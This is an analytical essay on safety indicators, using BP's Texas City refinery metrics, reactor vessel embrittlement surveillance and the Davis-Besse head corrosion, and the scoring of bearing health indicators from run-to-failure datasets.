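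Companies choose Tier 4 indicators to suit their own management systems. In testimony for API, Keim gave examples such as completed training, emergency drills and inspections of safety-critical equipment, including the inspection results. The drum alarm illustrates why those results matter.

The tiers run from the most lagging to the most leading, and people often picture them as a pyramid, with many small events at the base and a few disasters at the top. Reducing the events at the base will reduce those at the top only if they share causes. For example, repairing a hundred leaking steam joints would not have fixed the level alarm. A count of high levels in the tower was much more relevant, but it belongs to Tier 3, so the public would not normally see it.

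The CSB accepted the standard as an adequate response in its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), although the drafting committee had included no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders. The board based its decision on what the standard contained and how API had developed it, not on evidence that the indicators predict accidents. By April 2025, the board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). This completion rate has the same limitation as BP's.

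### Does it matter whether an indicator leads or lags?

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (*Safety Science*, 2009) that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators is unclear and matters less than people suppose. He compared HSE's guide with the Baker Panel's report and found that neither used the terms consistently.

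The Baker Panel gives failures of safety-critical alarms as an example of a lagging indicator. HSE instead classifies such a failure by how it is discovered. It contributes to a leading indicator if a technician finds it during a routine check, and to a lagging one if it comes to light after an incident.

Hopkins thought it more important that an indicator measure how well the plant is controlling the hazard. The events it counts also have to be frequent enough to show a trend. High liquid levels in the Texas City tower met both conditions. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Like a thinning pipe wall, a high level shows that one failure has already occurred and warns that another may follow. The computer stored the level readings, but operators did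 not report them and managers did not review them.

*Safety Science* published replies in the same issue. Urban Kjellén proposed a stricter definition, under which a leading indicator has to change before the level of risk does. A broken alarm would not qualify, because the risk has already risen, but a cut in the number of instrument technicians might. Johnny Dyreborg wanted to keep the distinction between leading and lagging indicators because it directs attention to the causal relation between them. Andrew Hale pointed out that people need indicators to monitor safety, to decide where to act and to motivate those who can act.

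Hopkins's test seems better for choosing what to measure, since an early signal about the wrong hazard is of little use. But timing still matters after that choice. A working high-level alarm would have given the crew some warning on the day, while a review of past startups could have warned managers years earlier. Kjellén's definition is useful for finding even earlier signs, although these are less directly related to the hazard and harder to validate.

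### Testing the indicators against later accidents

The case for these indicators rests mainly on investigations of single disasters, which are weak evidence that the indicators predict accidents. Investigators look back for warnings after an accident has happened. To test whether those warnings are predictive, they would need to know how often similar refineries had the same warnings and no disaster. The Baker Panel's data allow a rough check of two indicators, and the CSB supplies figures for a third.

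| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| Process safety actions closed (target 90%) | 95% | not given | 79% |

BP's five US refineries, with one disaster between them, are far too few to establish a relationship between losses of containment and disasters. Losses of containment at Texas City rose by 52% in two years, which looks like a clear warning, and the refinery had several times as many as any of the other four. However, the counts are not adjusted for a refinery's size or for how thoroughly its staff report leaks.

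The number of overdue inspections is a less convincing indicator. The total was lower in 2004 than in 2002, so anyone watching only this figure could have thought the refinery was improving. The total also hides large changes for individual types of equipment. Between 2003 and 2004, the number of relief valves overdue for inspection fell from 565 to 263, while the number of overdue tanks rose from 9 to 342.

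Comparing refineries is harder still. The Baker Panel found that some counted overdue inspections by piping system, while others counted every overdue point where inspectors measure the pipe wall's thickness. Whiting, in Indiana, counted both, and had 250 overdue systems and 51,870 overdue points at the end of 2005. Cherry Point, in Washington State, reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found overdue vessels and numerous overdue pipes there. Errors like these would tend to hide a real relationship between backlogs and accidents.

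The indicator also must be measured before the accident, because accidents prompt companies to catch up on maintenance. By the end of 2005, overdue inspections at Texas City had fallen from 1,788 to 133. A researcher who compared each refinery's accidents in 2005 with its backlog at the end of that year would have matched the worst disaster with a small backlog.

Staff surveys are another possible indicator. In late 2004 the refinery hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, which surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. In their report, two months before the explosion, the consultants said they had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe. The refinery's managers accepted the findings, but the warning applied to the whole site and did not identify the tower or its instruments. Such a survey can justify a broad inspection or a larger budget, but technicians can't use it to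 work out which alarm to repair.

A proper test would follow many plants, and even then the rarity of major accidents would be a problem. Suppose researchers follow 100 plants with good scores and 100 with poor scores for five years, and the true rates are one major accident per 100 plant-years in the first group and two in the second. They would expect about five accidents among the plants with good scores and ten among the others. But if the two groups were equally safe, chance alone would split 15 accidents at least that unevenly about 30% of the time, so the test could fail to confirm an indicator even if poor scores marked a doubling of risk.

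Companies can instead test whether Tier 3 and 4 indicators predict leaks, which are more common. *Process Safety Metrics*, a workshop from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, teaches them to test each of these indicators for its "leading value". A positive result would be useful, but it would show only that the indicator predicts leaks. The company would still have to argue that the leaks and the feared explosion have the same causes.

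### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in monetary policy in 1975. The law applies to measures of process safety as much as to measures of injuries, so BP could not have solved its problem simply by paying bonuses for a different figure.

The closure rate for process safety actions is hard to interpret. BP dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since then. Perhaps staff did less of the work once it stopped affecting their pay. But they may also have recorded some of the earlier actions as closed without completing them. The CSB found that staff checked off safety requirements they had not met, and that BP let maintenance workers close a job even if the work was incomplete.

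False closures can completely hide a decline in the number of actions completed. Suppose 100 actions fall due, and staff complete 80 and close another 15 without doing the work. Managers see a closure rate of 95%. If 100 more fall due the next year, and staff complete only 70 and falsely close 25, managers still see 95%.

Injury rates have a similar weakness, because workers can leave injuries unreported. A refinery plan from March 2005 warned that the site was not reporting all incidents because people feared the consequences. The Baker Panel cited an American safety standard which cautions that relying on injury figures alone can pressure organisations to "manage the numbers".

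One remedy is to have someone outside the bonus scheme check a random sample of closed jobs. If one closure in ten is false, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one false closure. The checker has to examine the equipment itself and test it as it operates in use, because a second person testing the drum alarm with a rod would also have passed it.

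## Reactor pressure vessels: planned test samples and an unplanned warning

The maintenance figures at Texas City measured how much work people had done, and nobody could show how well they predicted an explosion. Nuclear engineers have a far more direct indicator for one kind of ageing. They put samples of the reactor vessel's own steel inside the reactor, and every few years they take some out and break them.

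The pressure vessel is the thick steel container around a reactor's core and cooling water. If it burst, the emergency cooling systems could not cope, according to *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* (Rudland, Hiser and colleagues, 2022), a study by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The vessel's steel gradually becomes brittle, and the planned test samples track this change but no other damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the vessel's lid. Nobody had planned an indicator for this damage, although the leak had been clogging filters, fouling coolers and leaving rust for years.

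### How neutrons make steel brittle

Vessel steel is tough when warm, meaning it stretches before it breaks, but when cold it can be brittle and snap. Fast neutrons from the core knock atoms in the steel out of place, and the resulting defects make the steel harder to stretch. The temperature at which it changes from brittle to tough therefore rises over years of operation.

The danger is greatest if cold water suddenly floods a hot vessel that is still under pressure, an event called pressurised thermal shock. The inner surface cools but cannot shrink freely, and the resulting tension pulls open any crack there just as the steel around it becomes more brittle.

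Engineers measure embrittlement with the Charpy impact test. A technician swings a pendulum into a small notched bar and records how much energy the bar absorbs as it breaks. Engineers test bars at several temperatures to find the temperature at which the steel absorbs 41 joules. The transition-temperature shift is the difference between that temperature for irradiated steel and for the same steel when new.

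The bars sit in sealed surveillance capsules inside the vessel. According to the NRC, a capsule usually receives more neutrons than the vessel wall under otherwise identical operating conditions. The lead factor is the rate at which neutrons reach the capsule divided by the highest rate at the vessel's inner surface. With a lead factor of 3, ten years in the capsule correspond to thirty years at the wall. Few leading indicators are as direct as this one, because it measures the future condition of the same steel.

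Four US documents govern the use of the results. The first three are part of 10 CFR 50, the federal regulations for nuclear plants.

| Document | Role |
|---|---|
| Appendix G | Sets minimum toughness, and limits the pressure at each temperature as the reactor heats up or cools down |
| Appendix H | Requires surveillance of vessels that will receive more than a very low neutron dose |
| Section 50.61 | Sets limits to guard against pressurised thermal shock |
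| Regulatory Guide 1.99 | Gives a formula for predicting the shift |

The limits in section 50.61 apply to a reference temperature, which is the steel's starting transition temperature plus the shift and a safety margin. It must stay below 270°F (132°C) for plates, forgings and welds that run along the vessel, and below 300°F (149°C) for welds that run around it. If the reference temperature is nearing its limit, the operator can rearrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons reach the wall. NRC (1995) also added rules for annealing, which means heating the vessel to undo some of the damage.

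### From a broken bar to a date

Suppose the wall of a vessel receives 10¹⁸ fast neutrons per square centimetre in each full-power year (the equivalent of a year's running at full output). A capsule with a lead factor of 3 receives 3 × 10¹⁸ in the same time. The operator removes it after 10 full-power years, when its total dose, or fluence, is 3 × 10¹⁹. Charpy tests show a shift of 150°F.

The wall will reach the same fluence after 30 full-power years, so the operator has 20 years' notice of a 150°F shift. If the steel is a plate with a starting reference temperature of 60°F and the margin is 34°F, the reference temperature will then be 60 + 150 + 34 = 244°F, which is below the limit of 270°F.

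To find out when the plate will reach the limit, the operator has to extrapolate. The shift can grow to 270 − 60 − 34 = 176°F. Regulatory Guide 1.99 predicts it with the formula

shift = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log₁₀ f),

where f is the fluence in units of 10¹⁹ and CF is a number that depends on the steel's copper and nickel content. An operator with at least two sets of credible capsule results can fit CF to them instead. For simplicity, take the one capsule here. At f = 3, the term after CF is 1.29, so CF is 150 / 1.29, or about 116. The shift reaches 176°F when that term is about 1.51, which happens at f = 10. The wall gets there after 100 full-power years.

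That date is much less certain than the capsule result, because the formula's curve is so flat at high fluence that a small error in the predicted shift can change the date by decades. At 60 full-power years, the formula gives a shift of 167°F. If the true shift is 9°F larger, the plate reaches its limit 40 years earlier than predicted.

### Objections to the forecast

The calculation assumes that only the total number of neutrons matters, not how quickly they arrive. A capsule with a lead factor of 3 receives as many neutrons in 10 years as the vessel wall receives in 30. But atoms also move around in hot steel over time, so the wall could develop damage that the capsule has no time to develop, or lose defects that remain in the capsule. Engineers can check whether the rate matters by comparing capsules with different lead factors or by testing steel from retired vessels. A higher lead factor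 gives an earlier warning but makes the test less realistic, which is the usual trade-off in accelerated ageing.

The evidence against the formula itself, which dates from the 1980s, is firmer. Rudland and colleagues compared it with test results from reactors in the US and abroad. For plates and forgings, it began to predict too little embrittlement at a fluence of about 3 × 10¹⁹, and the error became statistically significant at 6 × 10¹⁹. There were too few results to judge welds at such fluences. About 19% of all the results fell more than two standard deviations from the prediction, compared with an expected share of about 5%. Slides from the NRC describe the flattening of the formula's curve at high fluence as "non-physical".

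More capsule results only partly solve this problem. Rudland and colleagues added hypothetical high-fluence results to one plant's real data and refitted the formula. This raised the curve, but large errors remained because refitting can change the chemistry factor (CF) but not the curve's shape.

They estimated the consequences for 21 reactors after 80 years of operation, choosing mostly plants with high fluence. They used a newer formula, E900-15 from the standards body ASTM, as the benchmark because it was more accurate. For the material that set each reactor's limits, the old formula gave values that were too low by up to about 60°F. Even so, with the newer formula, the highest estimated chance that pressurised thermal shock would drive a crack through the wall was about 1.6 in a billion per year, against an acceptance limit of one in a million.

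They were less reassuring about routine cooldowns, for which operators use the predicted shift to set the permitted pressure. In simulations of a pressurised water reactor cooling at the fastest permitted rate, errors of 20 to 50°F in the predicted shift raised the chance of failure above one in a million if the vessel had a crack of the assumed size. Most real cooldowns are gentler and such cracks are rare, so the average risk remains low. But a plant with only a few early capsule results could have an error of more than 150°F after 80 years, and its yearly risk could then exceed the limit.

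### Capsules that nobody tests

Such a plant needs new results, but the rules allow it to postpone them. Appendix H relies on an ASTM standard from 1982, when operators expected to run reactors for 40 years. The standard says to withdraw the last capsule when it has received between one and two times the fluence that the vessel wall will have received by the end of the plant's life. When a plant's licence is extended from 40 to 60 and then 80 years, the operator can postpone the withdrawal each time. Rudland and colleagues describe plants that have used one capsule to satisfy the requirement for all three periods. One plant with a licence for 80 years has results that represent only about 25 years of operation.

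The standard also lets an operator withdraw the last capsule and store it without testing it. NRC staff can check only whether a new schedule conforms to the standard, so they cannot reject one for leaving a long gap. In the extreme case, a plant could operate through 72 full-power years on test results that cover only 15. The steel in an untested capsule may have aged decades ahead of the vessel wall, but operators cannot use it to predict the wall's condition until someone breaks the test bars.

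Operators can get more from the samples that remain. *A Surveillance Option for Long-Term Operation that Optimizes Future Data Collection Needs* (Kirk, Hashimoto and Nomoto, 2024) suggests rebuilding used Charpy bars or cutting very small fracture specimens from existing material. Guidance for 80-year operation in *XI.M31 (NUREG-2191 R0)*, from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, allows operators to put stored capsules back into the reactor at a position with a suitable lead factor. EPRI's supplementary programme should also provide 27 more high-fluence results after 2028.

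### Where US regulation stands in 2026

NRC staff proposed in March 2022 to require more capsule tests during long-term operation and to correct the formula for high-fluence steel. The commissioners agreed in July 2025. According to *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking* (Poehler, 2026), they asked for a rule that ensures surveillance data cover a plant's whole projected period of operation. They did not want to confine operators to a single formula, and they told staff to explore whether AI could analyse existing embrittlement data to supplement future samples.

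Eight days after that decision, the NRC closed a petition to allow E900-15 as an alternative formula, having found no urgent safety problem, according to PRIA's *NRC Says No to New Math for Aging Reactor Steel*. NRC staff set out their preliminary views on the new rule in a white paper in June 2026, and Poehler reported that month that the rule still had no schedule. The agency then arranged a meeting for 17 November to discuss other formulas, direct measurement of fracture toughness and more flexible surveillance, according to NRC's *RPV Embrittlement and Surveillance for Long-Term Operation* (2026). In late August, NRC rules still referred to the 1982 standard.

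In July 2026 the NRC proposed reactor licensing reforms that would allow 40-year renewals and eventually 100 years of operation, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. Rudland and colleagues expect a quarter of US pressurised water reactors to pass 6 × 10¹⁹ within 80 years of operation, and half within 100. Longer licences would therefore put many more vessels in the range where the formula is known to fail.

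### The hole at Davis-Besse

Embrittlement is worst near the core, where the capsules are, but the damage at Davis-Besse was in the vessel's lid, or head. In March 2002, while the plant was shut down for refuelling, contractors were repairing cracked nozzles, the tubes through which the control rods enter the vessel. As they withdrew a machine from nozzle 3, the nozzle tipped sideways, although more than 6 inches of steel should have held it in place.

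NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches that went through 6.63 inches (17 cm) of carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining. This lining averaged about 0.3 inches (8 mm) thick, according to the operator's investigation, which Bergendahl (2002) sent to the regulator with *Confirmatory Action Letter Response*. The lining had been holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, although nobody had designed it to.

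The water in this kind of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction by absorbing neutrons. Some of this water had escaped through a long crack in nozzle 3. When the hot water reached the outside, it flashed into steam and left the acid behind. Dry boric acid does little harm to steel, but a wet solution can corrode it by about 4 inches a year, even when the leak is too small for the plant's instruments to measure directly.

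An industry group had considered this failure in 1993 and predicted that the head could corrode for six years before breaching the design code. The NRC accepted the conclusion that visual inspections would find a leak in time. But at a corrosion rate of 4 inches a year, acid could go through the head in about 20 months, and Davis-Besse refuelled only every two years. The worst-case P-F interval was therefore shorter than the time between inspections.

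### Filters, coolers, rust and a small leak

Radiation monitors drew air from the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, through filters that staff normally replaced once a month. In late 1998 boric acid began to clog the filters, and staff had to replace them weekly, and at times daily. In May 1999 a reddish-brown material appeared on the filters, and a laboratory identified it as rust (iron oxide). The particles were so fine that the laboratory thought they probably came from a very small steam leak.

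Boric acid also collected on the containment's air coolers. Workers cleaned them 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, and another 11 times before the shutdown in 2002. The coolers needed cleaning more often early in each fuel cycle, when the reactor water contained more boric acid. This pattern suggested that the boric acid was coming from the reactor water.

Inspectors saw the deposits on the head itself at three successive refuellings. In 1996 they saw a light dusting, with some rust-coloured material at one nozzle, but the access holes were so small that they could see only 50 to 60% of the surface. In 1998 more of the deposits were red or brown. By 2000 the deposits had formed heaps, and the camera got stuck. Staff blamed leaks from flanges above the head, though they had found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only minor leaks in 1998. Power washing left some deposits near the centre,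 where nozzle 3 was. Workers removed the washing equipment after one day because the head was due back on the vessel.

Measured leakage from unidentified sources stayed within the permitted limit of 1 gallon (3.8 litres) a minute. It was normally below 0.1 gallons a minute, rose about tenfold in late 1998 and peaked at 0.8. Most of the rise came from a change to the pipework in October 1998, which let leakage from the pressure relief valves escape into the containment. After staff reversed the change in May 1999, leakage fell only to between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute, and just after the reversal it was still three to five times the average for 1995 to 1998.

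The operator's investigators later covered the head inspections, cooler cleaning and filter clogging in a section on "lead indicators". While the plant was running, staff had treated the clogged filters and dirty coolers mainly as maintenance problems.

### A green indicator

The regulator's performance indicators gave no warning. In April 2000 the NRC introduced its Reactor Oversight Process, which uses colours to rate plants. The leakage indicator was green as long as unidentified leakage stayed below 0.5 gallons a minute, half the permitted limit. Davis-Besse's unidentified leakage never exceeded this threshold after the process began. Inspectors recorded many minor findings at the plant, also rated green, but none concerned the leakage or boric acid corrosion.

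The NRC task force points out that the 1999 peak of 0.8 gallons would have turned the indicator white and led to an extra inspection. That might have helped, but the relief valves caused most of that peak. After they were repaired, the indicator would have gone back to green while the nozzle was probably still leaking. A threshold based on the plant's own normal leakage would have been more useful, because even 0.2 gallons was more than twice the usual level.

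People at the NRC knew more than the indicator could show. Five inspection reports in a row discussed the leakage in 1999, and some mentioned the rust on the filters. But the summary managers used to assess the plant left out the rust, and they regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. In 2000 the senior inspector at the site knew about deposits on the head, considered them insignificant and did not tell his supervisor. The next year, an inspection team chose which problems to examine from a list of short descriptions. The entry for the head mentioned boric acid leakage, but not its red-brown colour or its volume of about 15 gallons.

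### Adding up weak signs

Each sign at Davis-Besse fell under a limit or routine with its own purpose, and staff could satisfy it without finding the leak.

| Sign | Limit or routine | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Shut down if unidentified leakage stays above 1 gallon a minute | Kept running |
| Clogged filters | Keep the radiation monitors working | Changed filters more often, moved the sampling points and had the licence condition relaxed |
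| Dirty coolers | Clean them when air pressure falls to a set level | Cleaned them and started planning the next cleaning |
| Deposits on the head | Decontaminate the head during refuelling | Removed what they could in the time available |

The licence banned operation with any leak through the pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles. But as long as nobody knew where a leak came from, the limit of 1 gallon applied. Finding the source could therefore force an immediate shutdown of a plant that could otherwise have kept running.

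Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that a leak is corroding the head, and then sees three signs, each four times as likely if the leak is corroding the head as if it is not. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, from 1:99 to 64:99, and the probability rises to about 39%. If all three reflect one underlying fact, such as acid in the air, they multiply the odds by 4 only once, and the probability rises to about 4%.

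The relief valves could plausibly explain the problems with the filters and coolers as well as the higher leakage, so counting these signs would not have identified the cause. Evidence that did not fit this explanation was more useful. The valves released steam, which carries much less boric acid than reactor water. If the valves had been the only cause of the clogging, it should have stopped after they were repaired in May 1999, but it continued. The rust showed that something was corroding steel, and few flanges were leaking, which cast doubt on the usual explanation for the deposits on the head.

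According to the task force, recognising that a nozzle was leaking required combining three facts: the plant had a persistent leak with no known source, carbon steel was corroding somewhere, and the flanges could not account for the deposits. The resident inspectors knew most or all of this by the 2000 refuelling. The operator's staff had the same evidence, but the number of engineers had fallen from 218 to 123 in ten years, and three people in turn had been responsible for the reactor coolant system since 1995. Many also believed that boric acid on a hot head would stay dry and harmless.

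As at Texas City, the false alarm rate is unknown, because the task force did not count similar signs at plants with sound heads. However, the industry had described the failure mode in advance, and acid had already corroded parts of a valve at Davis-Besse in 1998. A false alarm would have led to some radiation exposure and a longer refuelling stop to clean and inspect the head, which seems minor given the possible consequences.

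### Inspection after Davis-Besse

The discovery came from an inspection for cracks. In 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina had found cracks running around the plant's nozzles, which could make a nozzle break off. The NRC therefore asked operators of vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator wanted to wait until the spring refuelling, and the NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002.

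France had acted earlier. After a nozzle leaked at Bugey in 1991, the French regulator required operators to remove the insulation and look at the head at every refuelling. They also had to test nozzles with eddy currents, which can reveal cracks that visual inspection misses. Operators found it cheaper to replace heads than to keep inspecting cracked ones.

The NRC made similar changes after 2002. Its senior managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In 2003 the NRC ordered operators of pressurised water reactors to inspect the bare metal of the vessel head and test the nozzles for cracks, at intervals that depended on the head's condition and susceptibility to cracking. It later replaced the order with permanent requirements. The task force also wanted inspectors to respond to rising leakage well before it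 reached the licence limit.

Current British guidance covers both planned indicators and unexpected damage. *Ageing and degradation management*, a guide from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, recommends leading and lagging indicators, trends in plant data and surveillance specimens. It also advises inspectors to ask whether an operator has considered undetected ageing, walks through the plant to look for it and keeps photographs or video. The guide draws on SSG-48, the International Atomic Energy Agency's main guide to ageing management. Jacobs' *Beyond Design Life Expectations Phase 2 Technical Report* (2020), a review for ONR, found that guidance for other hazardous industries covered data management and trend tracking more fully than nuclear guidance did.

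In 2026 the NRC approved cutting resources for safety inspections at operating reactors by about 38%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The law firm notes that American plants generally have a high level of safety. More inspection hours might not have prevented the damage to the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse, since inspectors already had most of the evidence. But inspectors need time to investigate oddities such as rust on an air filter, and the NRC had reduced their opportunities to do so once before. The oversight system it introduced in 2000 ended the optional inspections that regional offices could use to follow up a suspected problem. In 2001 the NRC also cancelled its procedure for inspecting boric acid corrosion programmes because inspectors rarely used it.

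## Bearings run to failure in the laboratory: scoring candidate indicators

Bearings, unlike reactor heads, are cheap enough to destroy in large numbers to find out which signs of damage come first. A bearing lets a shaft turn with little friction, often on steel balls between two rings. Researchers run bearings on test rigs until they fail and record the vibration throughout. From the recordings they compute health indicators, numbers that represent how degraded a machine is. There are many candidate indicators, so researchers score them on how they change between the start of the test and the failure. The scores help to eliminate erratic indicators, but an indicator can score well and still give no useful warning.

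### Two test rigs

The PRONOSTIA rig comes from a research institute in Besançon, France. Nectoux, Gouriveau and colleagues explain in *PRONOSTIA* that they chose bearings because most failures of rotating machines involve them. The best-known data from the rig, released for a forecasting competition in 2012, cover 17 bearings. *Constraint-Guided Learning of Data-driven Health Indicator Models* (Tefera, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up. Each bearing carried more than its maximum dynamic load, so that it failed within hours. Two accelerometers, one vertical and one horizontal, recorded vibration for a tenth of a second every 10 seconds, and a thermocouple measured temperature. A bearing reached the end of its life when the vibration exceeded 20 times the acceleration due to gravity (20 g).

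The XJTU-SY dataset comes from Xi'an Jiaotong University in China. Its rig also has two accelerometers, which record for 1.28 seconds every minute (Choo, Park and colleagues, 2026, *Domain-Adaptive Health Indicator Learning with Degradation-Stage Synchronized Sampling and Cross-Domain Autoencoder*). Both rigs take 25,600 readings a second.

| Dataset | Speed (turns per minute) | Load (kilonewtons) | Bearings |
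|---|---|---|---|
| PRONOSTIA | 1,800 | 4.0 | 7 |
| PRONOSTIA | 1,650 | 4.2 | 7 |
| PRONOSTIA | 1,500 | 5.0 | 3 |
| XJTU-SY | 2,100 | 12 | 5 |
| XJTU-SY | 2,250 | 11 | 5 |
| XJTU-SY | 2,400 | 10 | 5 |

In both datasets a heavier load always goes with a lower speed, so nobody can use them to separate the two effects.

### From vibration to one number

The simplest health indicator is the root mean square (RMS), which measures the overall strength of the vibration. An engineer squares the readings, averages them and takes the square root. Another indicator, kurtosis, measures how spiky the vibration is. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *An Unsupervised Framework for Dynamic Health Indicator Construction*, point out that RMS shows the long-term trend but responds poorly to early faults, while kurtosis does the reverse.

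Engineers can also look for a particular kind of damage. If the outer ring has a pit, each ball strikes it as it passes, at a frequency of

(number of balls / 2) × (1 − ball diameter / pitch diameter) × turns per second,

where the pitch diameter is that of the circle through the centres of the balls. Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa (2025), in *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis*, give diameters of 7.92 mm and 34.55 mm for the XJTU-SY bearings. With eight balls and 35 turns a second, the balls strike the pit about 108 times a second. Stronger vibration near that frequency therefore suggests damage to the outer ring, although healthy bearings produce some vibration there too.

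Many indicators combine several measurements. *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings* (2026) uses two measures of vibration size and one of vibration strength near the expected defect frequency. It puts them on a common scale and finds the weighted combination that varies most. Other researchers use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a recording and then tries to reconstruct it. If they train it only on recordings from healthy bearings, its reconstruction errors should grow as the vibration becomes less like that of a healthy bearing.

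### Four scores, with more than four formulas

Monotonicity measures how consistently an indicator moves in one direction. In 2009 Coble and Hines, in *Identifying Optimal Prognostic Parameters from Data*, defined it for a single machine as

monotonicity = |upward steps − downward steps| / number of steps.

The series 1, 2, 3, 2.9, 4, 5 has four upward steps and one downward step, so its monotonicity is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. The score is based on the idea that mechanical parts do not repair themselves, so it is less suitable for batteries, which can recover a little when idle.

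The formula ignores the size of each step, so the small fall from 3 to 2.9 lowers the score as much as a large fall would. *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (2026) instead divides the net change by the total distance the indicator moves. For the same series, that gives 4 / 4.2, or about 0.95. In *Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026) use "monotonicity" to mean the correlation between the rank order of the values and time, which gives 0.94. A published monotonicity score is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

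Researchers disagree more fundamentally about trendability. Sun and colleagues and Tefera and colleagues define it as an indicator's correlation with time over one bearing's life. Bajarunas, Baptista and colleagues similarly expect an indicator to correlate with the number of operating cycles (*Health Index Estimation Through Integration of General Knowledge with Unsupervised Learning*, 2024).

Coble and Hines, however, use trendability to mean that the indicator follows the same shape in every machine. For each machine, they add the share of steps on which the indicator rises to the share on which its slope is increasing. They then subtract the standard deviation of these sums across machines from 1. MathWorks' *Perform Prognostic Feature Ranking for a Degrading System Using Diagnostic Feature Designer* also compares machines, but uses the smallest absolute correlation between their trajectories.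 If an indicator rises until halfway through every bearing's life and then falls back symmetrically, its trendability is 1 when defined as a shared shape and 0 when defined as correlation with time.

Prognosability measures whether different machines fail at similar values of the indicator:

prognosability = exp(−standard deviation of the values at failure / mean change from start to failure).

Suppose an indicator starts at 0 on three machines and reads 10, 10 and 13 when they fail. The mean change is 11 and the population standard deviation is about 1.41, so prognosability is exp(−1.41 / 11), or about 0.88. Prognosability is the most relevant score for setting an alarm threshold. An alarm set at 12 would miss two of the three failures, while one set at 8 would catch all three but go off when the third machine was still some way from failing.

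Robustness measures freedom from noise. Sun and colleagues fit a smooth trend and calculate

robustness = average of exp(−|reading − trend| / |reading|).

If a reading of 10 lies 1 above the trend, it contributes exp(−0.1), or 0.90. Adding 90 to every value would raise that to 0.99 without making the indicator any more informative. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues avoid this by dividing the deviation by the indicator's total range instead of by the reading.

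### What recent indicators score

Sun and colleagues designed an indicator whose next value should be predictable from its past values. For each of two loads, they trained an autoencoder on six PRONOSTIA bearings, with a penalty that pushed the indicator to keep rising, and tested it on a seventh.

| Test bearing | Indicator | Monotonicity | Trendability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 kN | RMS | 0.006 | 0.537 | 0.963 |
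| 4.0 kN | New indicator | 0.069 | 0.854 | 0.983 |
| 4.2 kN | RMS | 0.055 | 0.373 | 0.832 |
| 4.2 kN | New indicator | 0.105 | 0.639 | 0.984 |

The new indicator was better on every score, but its monotonicity of 0.069 means that it rose on only about 53% of steps, even after smoothing. This is less serious than it seems, because the recordings are 10 seconds apart and a bearing wears so little in that time that noise largely determines the direction of each step. Taking one reading every ten minutes would probably raise the score, so step-counting scores from rigs with different recording intervals are not comparable.

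Tefera and colleagues tested whether an indicator works on bearings it was not trained on. They trained an autoencoder on two bearings at each PRONOSTIA load, with constraints that made the indicator fall from 1 when a bearing was new to 0 at failure. A perfect trendability score was therefore −1. Average scores ranged from −0.95 to −0.99 on the six training bearings, and from −0.79 to +0.34 on the 11 others, with a mean of about −0.23. For three of those 11, the indicator tended to rise. They ran at the same loads and speeds as the training bearings, so differences between individual bearings were enough to cause this. Robustness stayed between 0.87 and 0.95 on the 11 bearings, so it gave little sign of the problem.

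Another version of their model was trained with more emphasis on putting the recordings in time order. It averaged about −0.64 on the new bearings, but its values varied so much between bearings that it would have been hard to set one threshold for all of them.

Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues provide a rare comparison with machines in service, having followed 21 factory robots for up to three years, during which five failed. Their indicator measures how often a joint's motor torque behaves in ways not seen during an early healthy period. Its rank correlation with time was 0.998 in a simulation but averaged 0.61 on the failed robots. Its prognosability was 0.54, the best of 11 methods, but this still means that the spread of values at failure was about 62% of the average change. Because only five robots failed, they describe such figures as "indicative rather than precise".

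### What the scores leave out

A clock contains no information about a bearing's condition, but it can still score well on some of these measures. Its reading always rises, correlates perfectly with time and has no noise, so it scores 1 on monotonicity, robustness and both kinds of trendability. Only prognosability gives it a lower score, and only if lifetimes vary. If three bearings last 5, 10 and 15 hours, the clock's prognosability is 0.66, which is higher than the best indicator scored on the robots. A running total of vibration has the same weakness, because it keeps rising even in a healthy bearing.

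A good alarm can score badly. Suppose an indicator stays at 0 for the first 90% of every bearing's life, then jumps to 1 and stays there. It would warn of every failure with 10% of the bearing's life left. But over 100 steps its monotonicity would be 0.01, since it rises only once, and its correlation with time would be about 0.52.

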